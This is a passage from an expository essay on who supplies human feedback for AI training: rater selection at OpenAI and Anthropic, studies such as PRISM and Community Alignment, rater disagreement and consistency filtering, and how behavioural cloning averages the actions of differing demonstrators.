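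The cutoffs were 75 percent agreement on each of the first two tests and a score of 6 on the third. These were soft limits, and the researchers made the final choice by judgement, using anonymised results.

A test of agreement with the researchers removes careless candidates, but it also removes careful people who disagree with them. Suppose candidates must match the researchers on at least 30 of 40 pairs of answers. Those who share the researchers' taste match them on 80 percent of pairs on average and pass 84 percent of the time. Those who care more about brevity match them on 70 percent and pass 31 percent of the time. If equal numbers of each apply, 73 percent of those who pass will share the researchers' taste. A careless candidate who also matches on 70 percent of pairs has the same chance of passing as one who prefers brevity, so the researchers can't tell them apart by score alone.

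OpenAI's selection was less mechanical than this, and the fourth test was meant to bring in people who knew about different groups. But two of the tests scored candidates by their agreement with the researchers' own judgements, and the researchers graded the third themselves. The procedure therefore measured candidates' understanding of many groups' sensitivities mainly by their agreement with a small group of OpenAI employees.

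Both OpenAI projects sent their raters a voluntary, anonymous survey. Stiennon and colleagues received 21 replies and Ouyang and colleagues received 19.

| | Summarisation raters (2020) | InstructGPT raters (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 62% | 44% |
| Most common nationalities | American 45%, Filipino 30% | Filipino 22%, Bangladeshi 22%, American 17% |
| White | 43% | 32% |
| Southeast Asian | 24% | 53% |
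| Age | 43% aged 20–29, none 60 or over | 74% aged 18–34, none 65 or over |
| University degree | 85% | 89% |

Neither pool looks much like the population of any one country or of the world. The raters were young and highly educated. Their nationalities differed enough between the two projects that OpenAI's raters were not one stable group, even though OpenAI recruited both pools partly through the same vendors.

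The InstructGPT figures are imprecise because more than half of the team of 40 did not answer the survey. Eight respondents said they were women, so women could have made up anywhere from about 20 to 75 percent of the team. The ethnicity categories may also have fitted some respondents badly, since there was no entry for South Asians although more than a fifth of respondents were Bangladeshi. The demographic questions covered only gender, ethnicity, nationality, age and education. They left out politics and religion, which might matter more when a rater chooses between two answers about a sensitive subject.

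The contractors agreed with one another on 72.6 percent of comparisons, and most comparisons went to only one of them because of the cost. If every pair were equally hard, a single rater would pick the majority's preferred answer about 84 percent of the time. Roughly one judgement in six would go against the majority, because the rater either made a mistake or wanted something different. With one judgement per pair, nobody can tell from the training data which pairs these are. Ouyang and colleagues point out that collecting several judgements could reveal where people disagree, and that the average preference may be the wrong target in such cases. For example, when a text mainly affects a minority group, developers might want to give more weight to raters from that group.

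### Whom InstructGPT was aligned to

Ouyang and colleagues name several groups whose preferences InstructGPT reflects, and they do not present it as a model of human preferences in general. The first group is the contractors, whom they describe as mostly English-speaking people living in the United States or Southeast Asia. The contractors judged as part of a paid job, under instructions from their employer. The researchers are the next group, because they wrote the instructions and answered questions about difficult cases in a chat room.

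The third group is OpenAI's customers, who wrote most of the prompts overall. They wrote 80 percent of the prompts used for the reward model, but contractors wrote 89 percent of those used for training on demonstrations. A customer's wishes may also conflict with those of the people who use its product. For example, a company might want a chat assistant to keep people on its website for as long as possible, when those people want a quick answer.

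Finally, the customers were not representative of everyone who used language models or was affected by them. For most of the project, OpenAI chose them from a waiting list whose first entries came from its own employees, which biased the list towards the employees' networks. Ouyang and colleagues say they are not claiming that any of these groups is the right source of preferences. They wanted to show that the method could align a model to a particular group for a particular use.

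### The test with new raters

To check whether InstructGPT satisfied only the 40 people who trained it, Ouyang and colleagues recruited a second group of raters who had produced none of the training data. These raters came from the same vendors but did not take the screening test. They preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, the model it was built from, at about the same rate as the original contractors.

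This is good evidence that InstructGPT had not merely learned the quirks of its own raters, but much weaker evidence that the wider public would agree with those raters. The new raters still came from Upwork and Scale AI, and the comparison was made easier by GPT-3's tendency to continue a prompt instead of answering it. Two people with opposite views on assisted dying would probably both prefer a clear answer about it to a list of further questions. Few prompts involved such differences anyway. In the reward model's training set, about 8 percent asked for an opinion and about 1 percent for a moral judgement. Ouyang and colleagues call the experiment preliminary and leave open how the models do with broader groups of users and on prompts where people disagree about the right behaviour.

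The new raters agreed with one another 77.3 percent of the time, more often than the screened contractors did. This is evidence against the idea that only raters selected for agreement with the researchers can judge consistently. It does not prove that the screening was unnecessary, because the two groups may not have judged equally difficult pairs.

Another experiment tested how well a reward model predicts the choices of people it has not learned from. The researchers divided the original contractors into five groups, trained a reward model on the comparisons from four groups, and used it to predict the choices of the fifth, repeating this for each group. On average, the reward models correctly predicted 69.6 percent of the choices made by people they had not learned from, compared with 72.4 percent for people they had. This difference is small, especially since two contractors would agree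 only about 73 percent of the time. However, all five groups had passed the same screening, so the experiment could not measure how well a reward model would predict the choices of people the screening had turned away.

### Anthropic's crowdworkers

Anthropic used a looser procedure for its assistant at about the same time. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) says the company recruited on Upwork and on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. On Mechanical Turk, it invited workers in the United States who held the platform's "master" qualification. The researchers had also tried the general and international workforce, but judged the quality to be considerably lower from spot checks, not a systematic study. Mechanical Turk workers supplied about 80 percent of the data.

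The workers talked with the model about any subject they liked. At each turn they saw two replies and chose the more helpful and honest one. In a separate task they tried to provoke harmful replies, and chose the more harmful of the two. Each worker was both the user and the rater, so unlike InstructGPT's contractors, they did not have to guess what a prompt meant. But the subjects depended on what the workers found interesting, and the researchers encouraged them to avoid repetition. The researchers suspected that people who had done the task many times drifted towards more esoteric conversations.

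Anthropic selected raters mainly by how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, not by how often they agreed with its researchers. The researchers guessed that people who wrote well and had interesting discussions would also be better judges of the replies. They reviewed the workers who had contributed most, roughly 20 people who accounted for about 80 percent of the data. They kept a list of the workers they preferred and continued with them throughout the project.

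This avoids rejecting people for disagreeing with the researchers, but it favours fluent writers. Someone who writes plain, repetitive messages may still judge well whether an answer about a tax form is helpful, and may resemble many of the eventual users more closely than a fluent writer does. The datasets contained about 162,000 comparisons. If 20 people supplied 80 percent of them, each made about 6,500 on average, so one person's habits could affect thousands of training examples.

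The researchers mostly let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, hoping that variety and the "wisdom of the crowd" would make the data as valuable as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. They told workers that lying is not helpful but did not expect much fact-checking, and workers often preferred replies with broken web links.

Anthropic's researchers later compared their own choices with the workers' and found that they agreed only about 63 percent of the time, which they considered poor compared with OpenAI's results. The figures are hard to compare directly, because open-ended conversation is a different task from summarising a post, and Anthropic sometimes asked workers to choose between two replies from the same model. OpenAI had also selected and trained its raters to agree with its researchers, so its higher figures partly measure how well the selection and training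 worked, and do not show how often people agree without them.

When Anthropic trained a reward model on the helpfulness data alone, the model's scores predicted the workers' choices with about the right level of confidence. If it gave a reply a 75 percent chance of winning, for example, workers chose that reply about 75 percent of the time. The researchers conclude that, within the range of scores they tested, users will prefer high-scoring replies at a predictable rate if those users are "well-represented by our crowdworker distribution". Accurately predicting the choices of a small group of American crowdworkers does not show that users meet this condition.

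### The end of Mechanical Turk

Amazon launched Mechanical Turk in 2005, and news broke in August 2026 that it would close on 30 September. More than 500,000 workers had once signed up, according to TechRadar's *Amazon is shutting down Mechanical Turk after 21 years*. Most of them had no influence on Anthropic's assistant, though a figure this large can make a crowd platform seem like a cross-section of the public. Anthropic invited only qualified workers in one country, some accepted, and about 20 people did most of the work.

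The platform's workers were not a random selection of the public. Kauffman (2026) writes in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* that the work was marketed to single parents, carers, people with disabilities and others who needed flexible hours and faced barriers to ordinary employment. Kauffman started in 2015, after a serious illness made working from home necessary, and came to rely on the platform as a full-time job. Krista Pawloski, in In These Times' *What the End of Amazon’s MTurk Tells Us About Today’s AI Race*, recalls a first job there in 2008, during maternity leave.

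Two former workers' accounts cannot show how common such circumstances were, but they suggest one reason why age, nationality and education may describe a crowd badly. A person who cannot leave the house for health reasons may judge an answer about claiming sick pay, or about managing alone with a small child, very differently from an office worker of the same age and education. A developer could match a country's census on every category in OpenAI's surveys and still have too many or too few people in this situation.

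How a developer pays raters can also affect who does most of the work and how carefully they do it. Anthropic's Mechanical Turk workers earned money per task and produced data much faster than its Upwork workers, whom it could easily pay by the hour. Anthropic found that hourly pay made it easier to encourage very high-quality conversations. When workers pointed out that one type of model took longer to reply, Anthropic raised the pay for conversations with it. Without the increase, people who depended on the income would have had a reason to avoid that model or hurry through the comparisons. OpenAI's summarisation project paid raters by the hour but required them to work at a minimum speed.

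The closure also means researchers can no longer go back to Mechanical Turk to check whether other workers there would have made the same choices as Anthropic's 20.

### Who writes the standard

All the paid raters worked under written guidance from the developer, but the amount varied widely. Anthropic gave its workers little beyond the request to choose the more helpful and honest reply. Stiennon and colleagues gave theirs a list of qualities in rough order of importance, from capturing the essence of the post to keeping its style. They also told raters that there were no hard rules for weighing one quality against another, and that they would learn how to do this through practice and feedback. Raters were meant to apply the researchers' standard even if they thought, for example, that accuracy should always come before essence.

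During the InstructGPT project, Ouyang and colleagues told contractors producing training data to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation, they told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". The contractors could still prefer an answer that was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, except on high-stakes subjects such as medical or legal advice.

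Suppose a user asks for a flyer claiming that a herbal tea cures flu. One answer includes the claim, and the other advertises the tea without it. A conscientious contractor following the training instructions should prefer the first answer, because it gives the user what they asked for, but under the evaluation instructions the same contractor should prefer the second, because the claim is false and concerns health. Replacing all 40 contractors with a perfectly representative sample of the world's population would not remove this difference, as long as the new raters followed their instructions.

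Raters still have to interpret their instructions. The evaluation instructions for InstructGPT ended by telling contractors to use their best judgement, and suggested that in borderline cases they ask themselves which answer they would rather receive from a helpful customer assistant. People who expect different things from customer service will answer that question differently. The contractors could also influence the rules somewhat, since the researchers amended instructions that turned out to be confusing or inconsistent.

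With AI feedback, a model does this interpreting, but somebody still has to write down whether avoiding a false claim about flu matters more than giving the user what they asked for.

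## How much do judgements depend on who is asked and how?

InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other on about 73 percent of comparisons, but that figure doesn't explain why they disagreed on the rest. They may have had different tastes, read the instructions differently, or had no preference and picked an answer anyway. Recruiting a different mix of people addresses only disagreement that comes from differences between people. Several research teams have therefore collected feedback from many more people and recorded who gave each answer.

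### Different people, different favourites

For *The PRISM Alignment Project*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, through the crowdwork platform Prolific in late 2023. Each participant filled in a survey, and almost all then talked with language models. The researchers asked each of them for six conversations: two about anything, two about something that reflected the participant's values, and two about something controversial in their community. Up to four of 21 models replied to each opening message. The participant rated every reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 that the participant couldn't see. The researchers instructed every model to keep its replies to 50 words, so that length would affect the ratings less.

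The UK and US samples roughly matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity. Kirk and colleagues do not claim that these samples fully represent the two countries, because they were small and contained only online workers.

Survey participants mostly agreed that answers should be factual, fluent and helpful, rating the importance of these qualities at 86 to 89 on average on a scale of 0 to 100. They rated the importance of a model reflecting their values at 54 on average, with a standard deviation of 26.

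They also preferred different models. Kirk and colleagues ranked the models by how often each beat the others, then repeated the ranking 1,000 times with 100 randomly drawn participants each time. The middle of the ranking changed considerably from one draw to the next. The ranking also varied by region. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among US participants than overall, while Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among people born in Africa. The subject of the conversation mattered too. Zephyr 7B, a small model, did badly in unguided conversations but well in controversial ones.

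These figures do not isolate the effect of region. Participants wrote their own prompts, so people in Kenya and Texas may have been judging answers to different questions. Kirk and colleagues reduced this problem by using only the 1,246 participants with a balanced set of conversation types, but the prompts still differed. Some regional groups may also have had as few as 20 members. If random groups of 100 produce different rankings, chance could easily explain some of the regional changes.

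The evidence that no single model suits everyone is stronger. In the US sample, the most popular model usually appeared alongside three others. Participants chose it on average 45 percent of the time, which is well above the 25 percent expected by chance but still less than half.

Kirk and colleagues also simulated what would happen if 100 people from one group chose a model for everybody. Average satisfaction in the US sample was slightly higher when 100 white Americans chose than when a representative 100 did, but non-white participants were worse off, which the average alone would not show.

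### The same choices in five countries

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) removed the main ambiguity in PRISM by drawing everyone's prompts and answers from the same set. The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, matching each country's population on age, gender, education and region. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for a wedding toast or for help choosing a present for a niece, and picked the best of four answers. Professional translators put the prompts and answers into the local languages.

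One of the four answers was the default from Meta's Llama 3.3 model. The researchers selected the other three to express different values. For most prompts, they used one of two dimensions that political scientists drew from the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular and rational ones. The other runs from survival values, such as economic and physical security, to self-expression. A traditional or survival answer counted as 0, a balanced one as 0.5, and a secular or self-expressive one as 1. A person's score on each dimension was the average of the numbers assigned to the answers they chose.

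Scores varied widely within each of the five countries, but the distributions looked much alike. This is surprising because the same two dimensions explain large differences between countries in the World Values Survey. But that survey covers God, abortion and national pride, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that everyday requests may not bring out the same differences. If so, a quota of raters from each country might matter a great deal for questions about abortion but very little for requests for wedding toasts.

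The variation within countries is probably smaller than it looks. Zhang and colleagues left out every choice of the default answer, which Americans picked 61 percent of the time. About 14 of each person's 20 prompts concerned these two dimensions, so if they were divided equally, a typical American's score on each dimension depended on only about three choices. If people picked three answers at random, about 30 percent of them would score below 0.2 or above 0.8. Chance affects the comparison between countries much less, because it largely averages out over 3,000 people. But Indians picked the default answer only 35 percent of the time, a clear difference between the countries that the comparison leaves out.

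Raters can express only the preferences that the available answers allow. Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. A religious rater might want the reply to mention faith, but if all four answers are secular, the rater's choice will be recorded as a preference for one secular answer over the other three. Zhang and colleagues found that when models produced four answers independently, the set included a traditional answer only 15 percent of the time and a survival-oriented one only 30 percent of the time. Asking a single model to write four answers that "represent diverse values" raised these figures to 60 and 53 percent.

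The researchers then used a language model to simulate raters who always favoured one kind of value, and trained other models on its choices. Training hardly changed the models when the answers had been produced independently, but when the answers were deliberately varied, the fine-tuned models expressed the favoured value more strongly than the originals in about 70 to 90 percent of comparisons. Recruiting additional religious raters would have achieved little with the independent answers, because so few of those answers were religious.

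Zhang and colleagues built a separate dataset, Community Alignment, using deliberately varied answers. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries. Unlike the YouGov sample, these annotators are not nationally representative, although the dataset includes a subset balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can study disagreement about the same answers.

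### Preferences that reverse between datasets

Developers often combine feedback from several sources, which makes sense only if the sources reward similar behaviour. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, tested this on seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. Their method has four steps:

1. A program converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtracts one answer's list from the other's.
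2. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder learns to describe these differences with 32 features, using only about four for any one pair.
3. A language model reads pairs in which a feature is strong and describes it in words, such as "uses emojis". Another model checks the description against 300 other pairs.
4. A regression estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, with the difference in length held constant.

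On average, these features improved on guessing by about two thirds as much as a reward model did, so they capture much of what raters rewarded. The table gives one example from each of five datasets. LMArena is a public website where visitors vote between two models' answers, and the Reddit data uses votes on comments written by people.

| Dataset | Who judged | Feature of the answer | Change in chance of winning |
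|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Anthropic's crowdworkers | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 points |
| LMArena | Website visitors | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| PRISM | Prolific participants | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 points |
| Community Alignment | Paid annotators in five countries | Emphasises sustainability | −34 points |
| Reddit | Forum users | Offers anecdotes or encouragement instead of guidance | +10 points |

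Movva and colleagues compared the datasets by having a language model look for the same features in 10,000 pairs from each. Some preferences reversed between datasets. Flippant jokes helped an answer on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it in Anthropic's data. An informal tone was a strong advantage on LMArena and the biggest disadvantage in PRISM.

Movva and colleagues held length constant, but the prompts, the answers and the raters' task all differed between datasets, so their results don't show that LMArena's visitors are simply more relaxed people than PRISM's participants. A visitor who has just asked LMArena for something forbidden wants an answer, while Anthropic paid its workers to identify harmful replies. The same person might well mark a refusal down on LMArena and reward it when working for Anthropic.

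The preferences researchers can find also depend on how they generate the answers people judge. PRISM and Community Alignment both asked people to start conversations about their values. In PRISM, where 21 models answered independently, the answers differed mostly in style and in whether the model engaged with the topic. In Community Alignment, where one model wrote deliberately varied answers, they differed more in content.

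The 34-point penalty for sustainability is large, but it may show that Community Alignment's annotators disliked off-topic answers rather than environmentalism. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability usually had nothing to do with the question, and 75 percent of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. A person who asks for a quick dinner recipe may reject a lecture about farming without opposing sustainable farms. A reward model trained on these choices could still learn to mark down environmental advice when somebody asks for it.

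### Predicting a person from a group

Developers who try to diversify their raters usually do so by age, gender, ethnicity or country. This works best if people in the same category make similar judgements. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested how much these categories reveal about individuals. It combined five datasets in which 2,614 raters in the United States had judged the intimacy or sentiment of tweets, the offensiveness of Reddit comments, the politeness of emails, or the safety of chatbot conversations.

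Orlikowski and colleagues trained a language model, Llama 3 8B, to predict the rating that a particular person gave to a particular text. One version received only the text. A second also received the rater's age, gender, race and education, a third received the text and the rater's identification number, and a fourth received all of this information. The researchers trained each version 30 times to reduce the influence of chance.

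Demographic information slightly improved the model's predictions of how raters it had already seen would judge new texts. The rater's identification number helped much more, and adding demographics to it brought no further improvement. For new raters, demographics gave almost no advantage over the text alone.

The model seems to have used demographic descriptions mainly to recognise individuals. If a dataset contains only one Asian man over 60 with a doctorate, that description identifies him as well as his name would. Orlikowski and colleagues found that the improvement came mostly from raters with a unique combination of characteristics, with no consistent gain for raters whose combination was common.

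Other researchers reached different conclusions. Orlikowski and colleagues cite a study by Fleisig and colleagues in which demographics improved predictions and identification numbers made them worse. They also cite Sap and colleagues, who found clear effects of race on judgements of offensiveness, using texts chosen because they concerned race. Demographics may therefore matter much more for some subjects than for a general mix of tweets and emails. In several datasets that Hu and Collier analysed, including three of these five, raters' characteristics explained less than 10 percent of the variation in ratings.

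An effect of that size is of little use for predicting one person's judgements, but it can still distort an average. Suppose a population consists of two equally large groups, and membership explains 10 percent of the variation in how harshly people rate offensive comments. If the ratings in each group follow a bell curve, a random member of the harsher group will give a harsher rating than a random member of the other group only about 68 percent of the time. But if a developer recruits 100 raters from the harsher group alone, their average will be about 0.3 standard deviations harsher than the population's. This bias is three times the typical chance error for a sample of that size, and recruiting more people from the same group would not reduce the bias.

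Demographic quotas help prevent a lopsided average, but one person's judgements still don't reliably represent a whole demographic group. A developer who hires a single Brazilian woman over 60 will mostly learn her individual preferences. Quotas can also miss differences that matter. In the Community Alignment dataset, annotators differed most in whether they preferred answers in paragraphs or bulleted lists. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18 percent preferred paragraphs, although the group as a whole strongly preferred lists.

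### Three psychiatrists

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 answers from four language models to invented messages about mental health. The messages covered conditions such as depression, psychosis and ADHD at different levels of severity. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes practising with the rating scales and discussing their differences. They then independently rated each answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including correctness, empathy and potential harm, without knowing which model had written it.

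Jafari and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which estimates the share of variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the answers. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the eight factors, and researchers conventionally call anything below 0.40 poor. Across all ratings it was 0.27, so about 73 percent of the variation came from disagreement and error.

The low correlation suggests more disagreement than the ratings themselves show, since they were typically only about half a point from the average of the three. A correlation can be low simply because the answers are similar in quality, which leaves little difference to detect. The psychiatrists disagreed most about answers that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts, with an average deviation of 0.60 points for each, and least about ADHD, at 0.46.

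The most revealing disagreement was about "boundaries and ethical disclaimers", or how clearly an answer conveyed the limits of what an AI can do. One psychiatrist, Rater C, gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2, including almost all of those that Rater A gave a 4. In interviews afterwards, C said that to get a high mark, an answer had to explicitly remind the user that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the answer did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

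The three psychiatrists also differed more broadly. Psychiatrist A looked first for anything that could hurt the user. B worried that a safe but cold answer would drive away someone who needed help. C thought that advice suitable for one cultural community could be completely wrong for another. Jafari and colleagues argue that these are legitimate clinical outlooks, and that averaging them produces a standard that none of the three holds.

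The study shows that trained experts can disagree for considered reasons, but not how often they do. Jafari and colleagues recruited only three psychiatrists and deliberately chose people with different specialties and approaches. The psychiatrists also did not discuss their disagreements afterwards, although such discussion had resolved much of the disagreement between researchers in OpenAI's summarisation project. Jafari and colleagues doubt that more preparation would have resolved the remaining differences, but they did not test this.

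The result also applies more directly to scores than to comparisons. If C gives nearly every answer a 2 for boundaries, C would probably call most pairs a tie on that factor, and the comparisons would not show the gap between C's usual score and A's. The gap would still affect a safety test that counts how many answers pass a fixed mark.

### Answers without an opinion behind them

The studies discussed so far mostly treat a rating as evidence of what somebody prefers. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this is often wrong, especially for questions about values. They draw on decades of research into surveys and decision-making, and describe three ways a response can fail to measure a preference.

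A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were often only weakly related. Many seemed to have answered just to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

A constructed preference is one that a person forms while answering, using whatever considerations come to mind. For example, people respond differently to a treatment when it is described as having a 90 percent survival rate than when it is described as having a 10 percent death rate. Such an answer reflects some of what the person cares about, but another wording might have produced a different answer.

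Finally, raters may interpret the same question differently. "Helpful" may mean informative to one rater and emotionally supportive to another. Both may have firm preferences, but adding up their ratings would combine two different things. The psychiatrists' dispute about boundaries is at least partly a difference in interpretation. A rubric that required an explicit reminder would probably have brought A's marks much closer to C's, although A might still have thought the reminder unnecessary.

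Ghafouri and colleagues propose four tests of whether a rater's answers are consistent:

- **Time:** does the rater give the same answer to the same item on another occasion?
- **Wording:** does the answer stay the same when the question means the same thing but uses different words?
- **Order:** does the rater still prefer the same answer when the two swap places?
- **Related items:** does the rater take a similar position on different questions about the same value?

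The score for each of the first three tests is the share of repeated items on which the rater gives the same answer. On a 100-point scale, answers within about 15 points can count as the same. None of the four tests would detect a rater like C, who consistently applies an unusual reading of a word.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in PRISM and in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rated how harmful prompts are. In PRISM they found 683 cases where one person had rated two very similar exchanges, and in 136 of these the scores differed by at least 15 points. In 44 cases the prompt, answer and model were identical. One participant scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. They classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences.

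These proportions describe only the inconsistent cases, so they do not show how common non-attitudes are. Kirk and colleagues had also compared repeated ratings of identical answers in PRISM, and found a median difference of 1 point and an average of 5.8, so most ratings changed very little and a few changed a lot. Some of the large changes may have had a reason, because participants saw up to four replies together, and a plain greeting might deserve a lower score next to three charming ones.

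PluriHarms compared ratings of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. Across three such pairs, 16.7 percent of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. But this figure depends on the researchers' view of which prompts are equivalent. Raters as a group saw a difference between the two reactor prompts, scoring the first 80 on average and the second 65.

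Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better than another, and that many of the comparisons used in RLHF are of this kind. They also accept that training on a weak preference can be reasonable, for example when someone chooses A over B in 75 percent of contexts.

A strict consistency test would exclude many people who have a real but mild preference. Someone who picks A 75 percent of the time will repeat their earlier choice on about 63 percent of occasions, compared with 50 percent for someone who flips a coin. Ten repeated items are too few to tell the two apart reliably.

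### Does filtering remove noise or people?

When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from PluriHarms, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6 percent of prompts. Removing the same number of raters at random would also change some verdicts, because close votes can depend on a few people. But the inconsistent raters also differed systematically from the others, with the less consistent half giving harm ratings 13 points lower, on a scale of 0 to 100, than the more consistent half.

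If the less consistent raters were just careless, filtering them out would be an improvement. Random clicking could explain part of why they seemed lenient, but not the whole gap. Someone who clicks at random averages 50, which is too low for a very harmful prompt. But the 100 raters gave an average score of 6.2 to a harmless question about where the head of Goldman Sachs went to college, so even if everyone else gave it zero, at most about 12 could have been clicking at random. If all 12 were in the less consistent half and everyone else rated every other prompt at 90, the random clickers would lower their half's average by only about 10 points.

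Some people may have answered easy questions carefully and guessed at difficult ones, as the theory of non-attitudes predicts. Another possible explanation is that the test favours people who give extreme ratings. If two raters are equally unsteady, each might give a score ten points above or below their real opinion. A rater who thinks a prompt deserves 60 will then record either 50 or 70, and the test counts a switch between these as inconsistent because they are 20 points apart. A rater who thinks it deserves 98 will record either 88 or the maximum of 100, which are only 12 points apart, and will always pass. On a set of mostly harmful prompts, filtering would then remove people with moderate opinions and keep those with severe ones.

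The published results cannot distinguish between these explanations, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering produces better reward models. In a different test, OpenAI's summarisation team left out the raters who agreed least with others, and its reward model did not improve.

Filtering out inconsistent raters could also change a panel's standard without anyone noticing. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of raters' inconsistency. If a developer dropped the less consistent half of the PluriHarms raters, the remaining half would probably have much the same mix of ages, genders and political views as before, but its average harm rating would be 6 to 7 points higher.

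## What does a learner copy when its demonstrators differ?

When demonstrators disagree, the learner still has to act, and its training objective determines how it combines their behaviour. Suppose 100 drivers each steer once around an obstacle in the middle of the road. Seventy pass on the left, recorded as −1, and 30 pass on the right, recorded as +1. Both routes are safe, but a car that steers anywhere near 0 hits the obstacle.

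### Copying the split

Behavioural cloning trains a policy to predict the demonstrator's action from the situation, often with a likelihood objective, which favours the policy that gives the recorded actions the highest probability. If the policy passes on the left with probability p, the probability of the 70 left passes and 30 right passes is p⁷⁰ × (1 − p)³⁰, which is highest when p is 0.7. A larger p would make the left passes more probable, but the right passes so much less probable that the product would fall. The ideal learner therefore goes left 70 percent of the time, as the drivers did as a group.

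*Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning* (2025) gives the general formula for the policy behind a mixed dataset:

π(a | s) = w₁(s) · π₁(a | s) + w₂(s) · π₂(a | s) + …

Here π₁ and π₂ are the policies of the individual demonstrators, and w₁(s) and w₂(s) are their shares of the data in situation s. *Learning from Observation* (Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes cloning as minimising the KL divergence between the expert's policy and the learner's, which is zero only when the two agree. When several people demonstrate, the expert's policy is the average of their policies, weighted by these shares, and a learner with enough data and a flexible enough policy will copy that average.

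The weights can change from moment to moment. Once the car has swung left, all the recordings from that position come from drivers who passed on the left, so the learner continues left instead of changing sides halfway.

### Steering down the middle

Steering is a continuous action, and a learner commonly predicts it as a single number, trained to minimise squared error. For the 100 drivers, the total squared error of a steering value a is 70(a + 1)² + 30(a − 1)², which is lowest at the mean, −0.4. No driver chose that value, and it steers the car into the obstacle. Its average squared error is still lower than that of always passing on the left at −1 (0.84 compared with 1.2).

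*Behavior Transformers* (2022) explains that squared error is a special case of the likelihood objective, in which the policy can only be a single bell curve of fixed width. Such a policy cannot express "left or right", so its best fit is a curve centred between the two, and more data would not change that. *Primary-Fine Decoupling for Action Generation in Robotic Imitation* (2026) divides the remaining error into variation among people who do the task in the same way and the distance between the different ways, neither of which a single prediction can remove.

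Real robots make this mistake. *Manipulate by Seeing* (2023) recorded 100 demonstrations of a robot pushing a block past an obstacle, half to the left and half to the right. The policy trained with squared error pushed the block straight into the obstacle. *Controlling Steering with Energy-Based Models* (2023) tested cars on three stretches of real road where a driver might reasonably have turned off. A policy trained with squared error swerved towards the side road in 89 percent of passes, compared with 33 percent for a policy that could represent several separate actions. These figures come from only nine passes per policy. The policies that swerved less also did not need fewer interventions overall, probably because little of the route involved a choice.

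Newer policies can often avoid choosing an action midway between the demonstrated ones. A diffusion policy starts from random noise and refines it step by step into an action. *Diffusion-2BC* (2026) notes that this lets it produce different actions in similar situations. But *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a policy of this general kind converts noise to actions smoothly, it cannot give substantial probability to many widely separated actions. To do that, it needs either very abrupt transitions or some in-between actions that nobody demonstrated. The policy can therefore lose a less common way of doing a task even when the training objective would preserve it.

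### Volume, not heads

The weights in the mixture depend on how much data each person supplies. Suppose one of the drivers who pass on the right records 99 passes, which is half of the data, while everyone else still records one. Seventy of the 100 drivers still pass on the left, but 128 of the 198 passes are now on the right. The likelihood learner therefore goes right 65 percent of the time, and the squared-error learner steers to +0.29.

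Slower demonstrators can also have more influence on the learner, because their recordings contain more time steps and standard cloning counts every pair of situation and action equally, as *Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets* (2025) notes. Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*, measured this effect in Robomimic, a dataset in which people control a simulated robot arm remotely. Its creators labelled two of the six operators "Better", two "Okay" and two "Worse", according to their experience. In the Square task, which involves placing a square nut on a rod, the Worse operators took 1.93 times as long as the Better ones. If these two groups each supplied half of the demonstrations, the Worse operators would therefore supply 66 percent of the training data.

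A developer can correct this by drawing every demonstration equally often, however long it is. Drawing every person equally often would also restore the 70 to 30 split among the drivers, if the dataset records who made each demonstration.

### From a mixture to a majority

A policy that has learned the split does not have to reproduce it. Developers often make a trained model's choices less random by lowering a setting called the temperature. A common method raises each probability to the power of one divided by the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to one. For the policy that goes left 70 percent of the time, a temperature of 0.5 raises the figure to 84 percent, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to almost 100. At 0.1, the policy still holds information about the drivers who passed on the right, but it hardly ever goes right itself.

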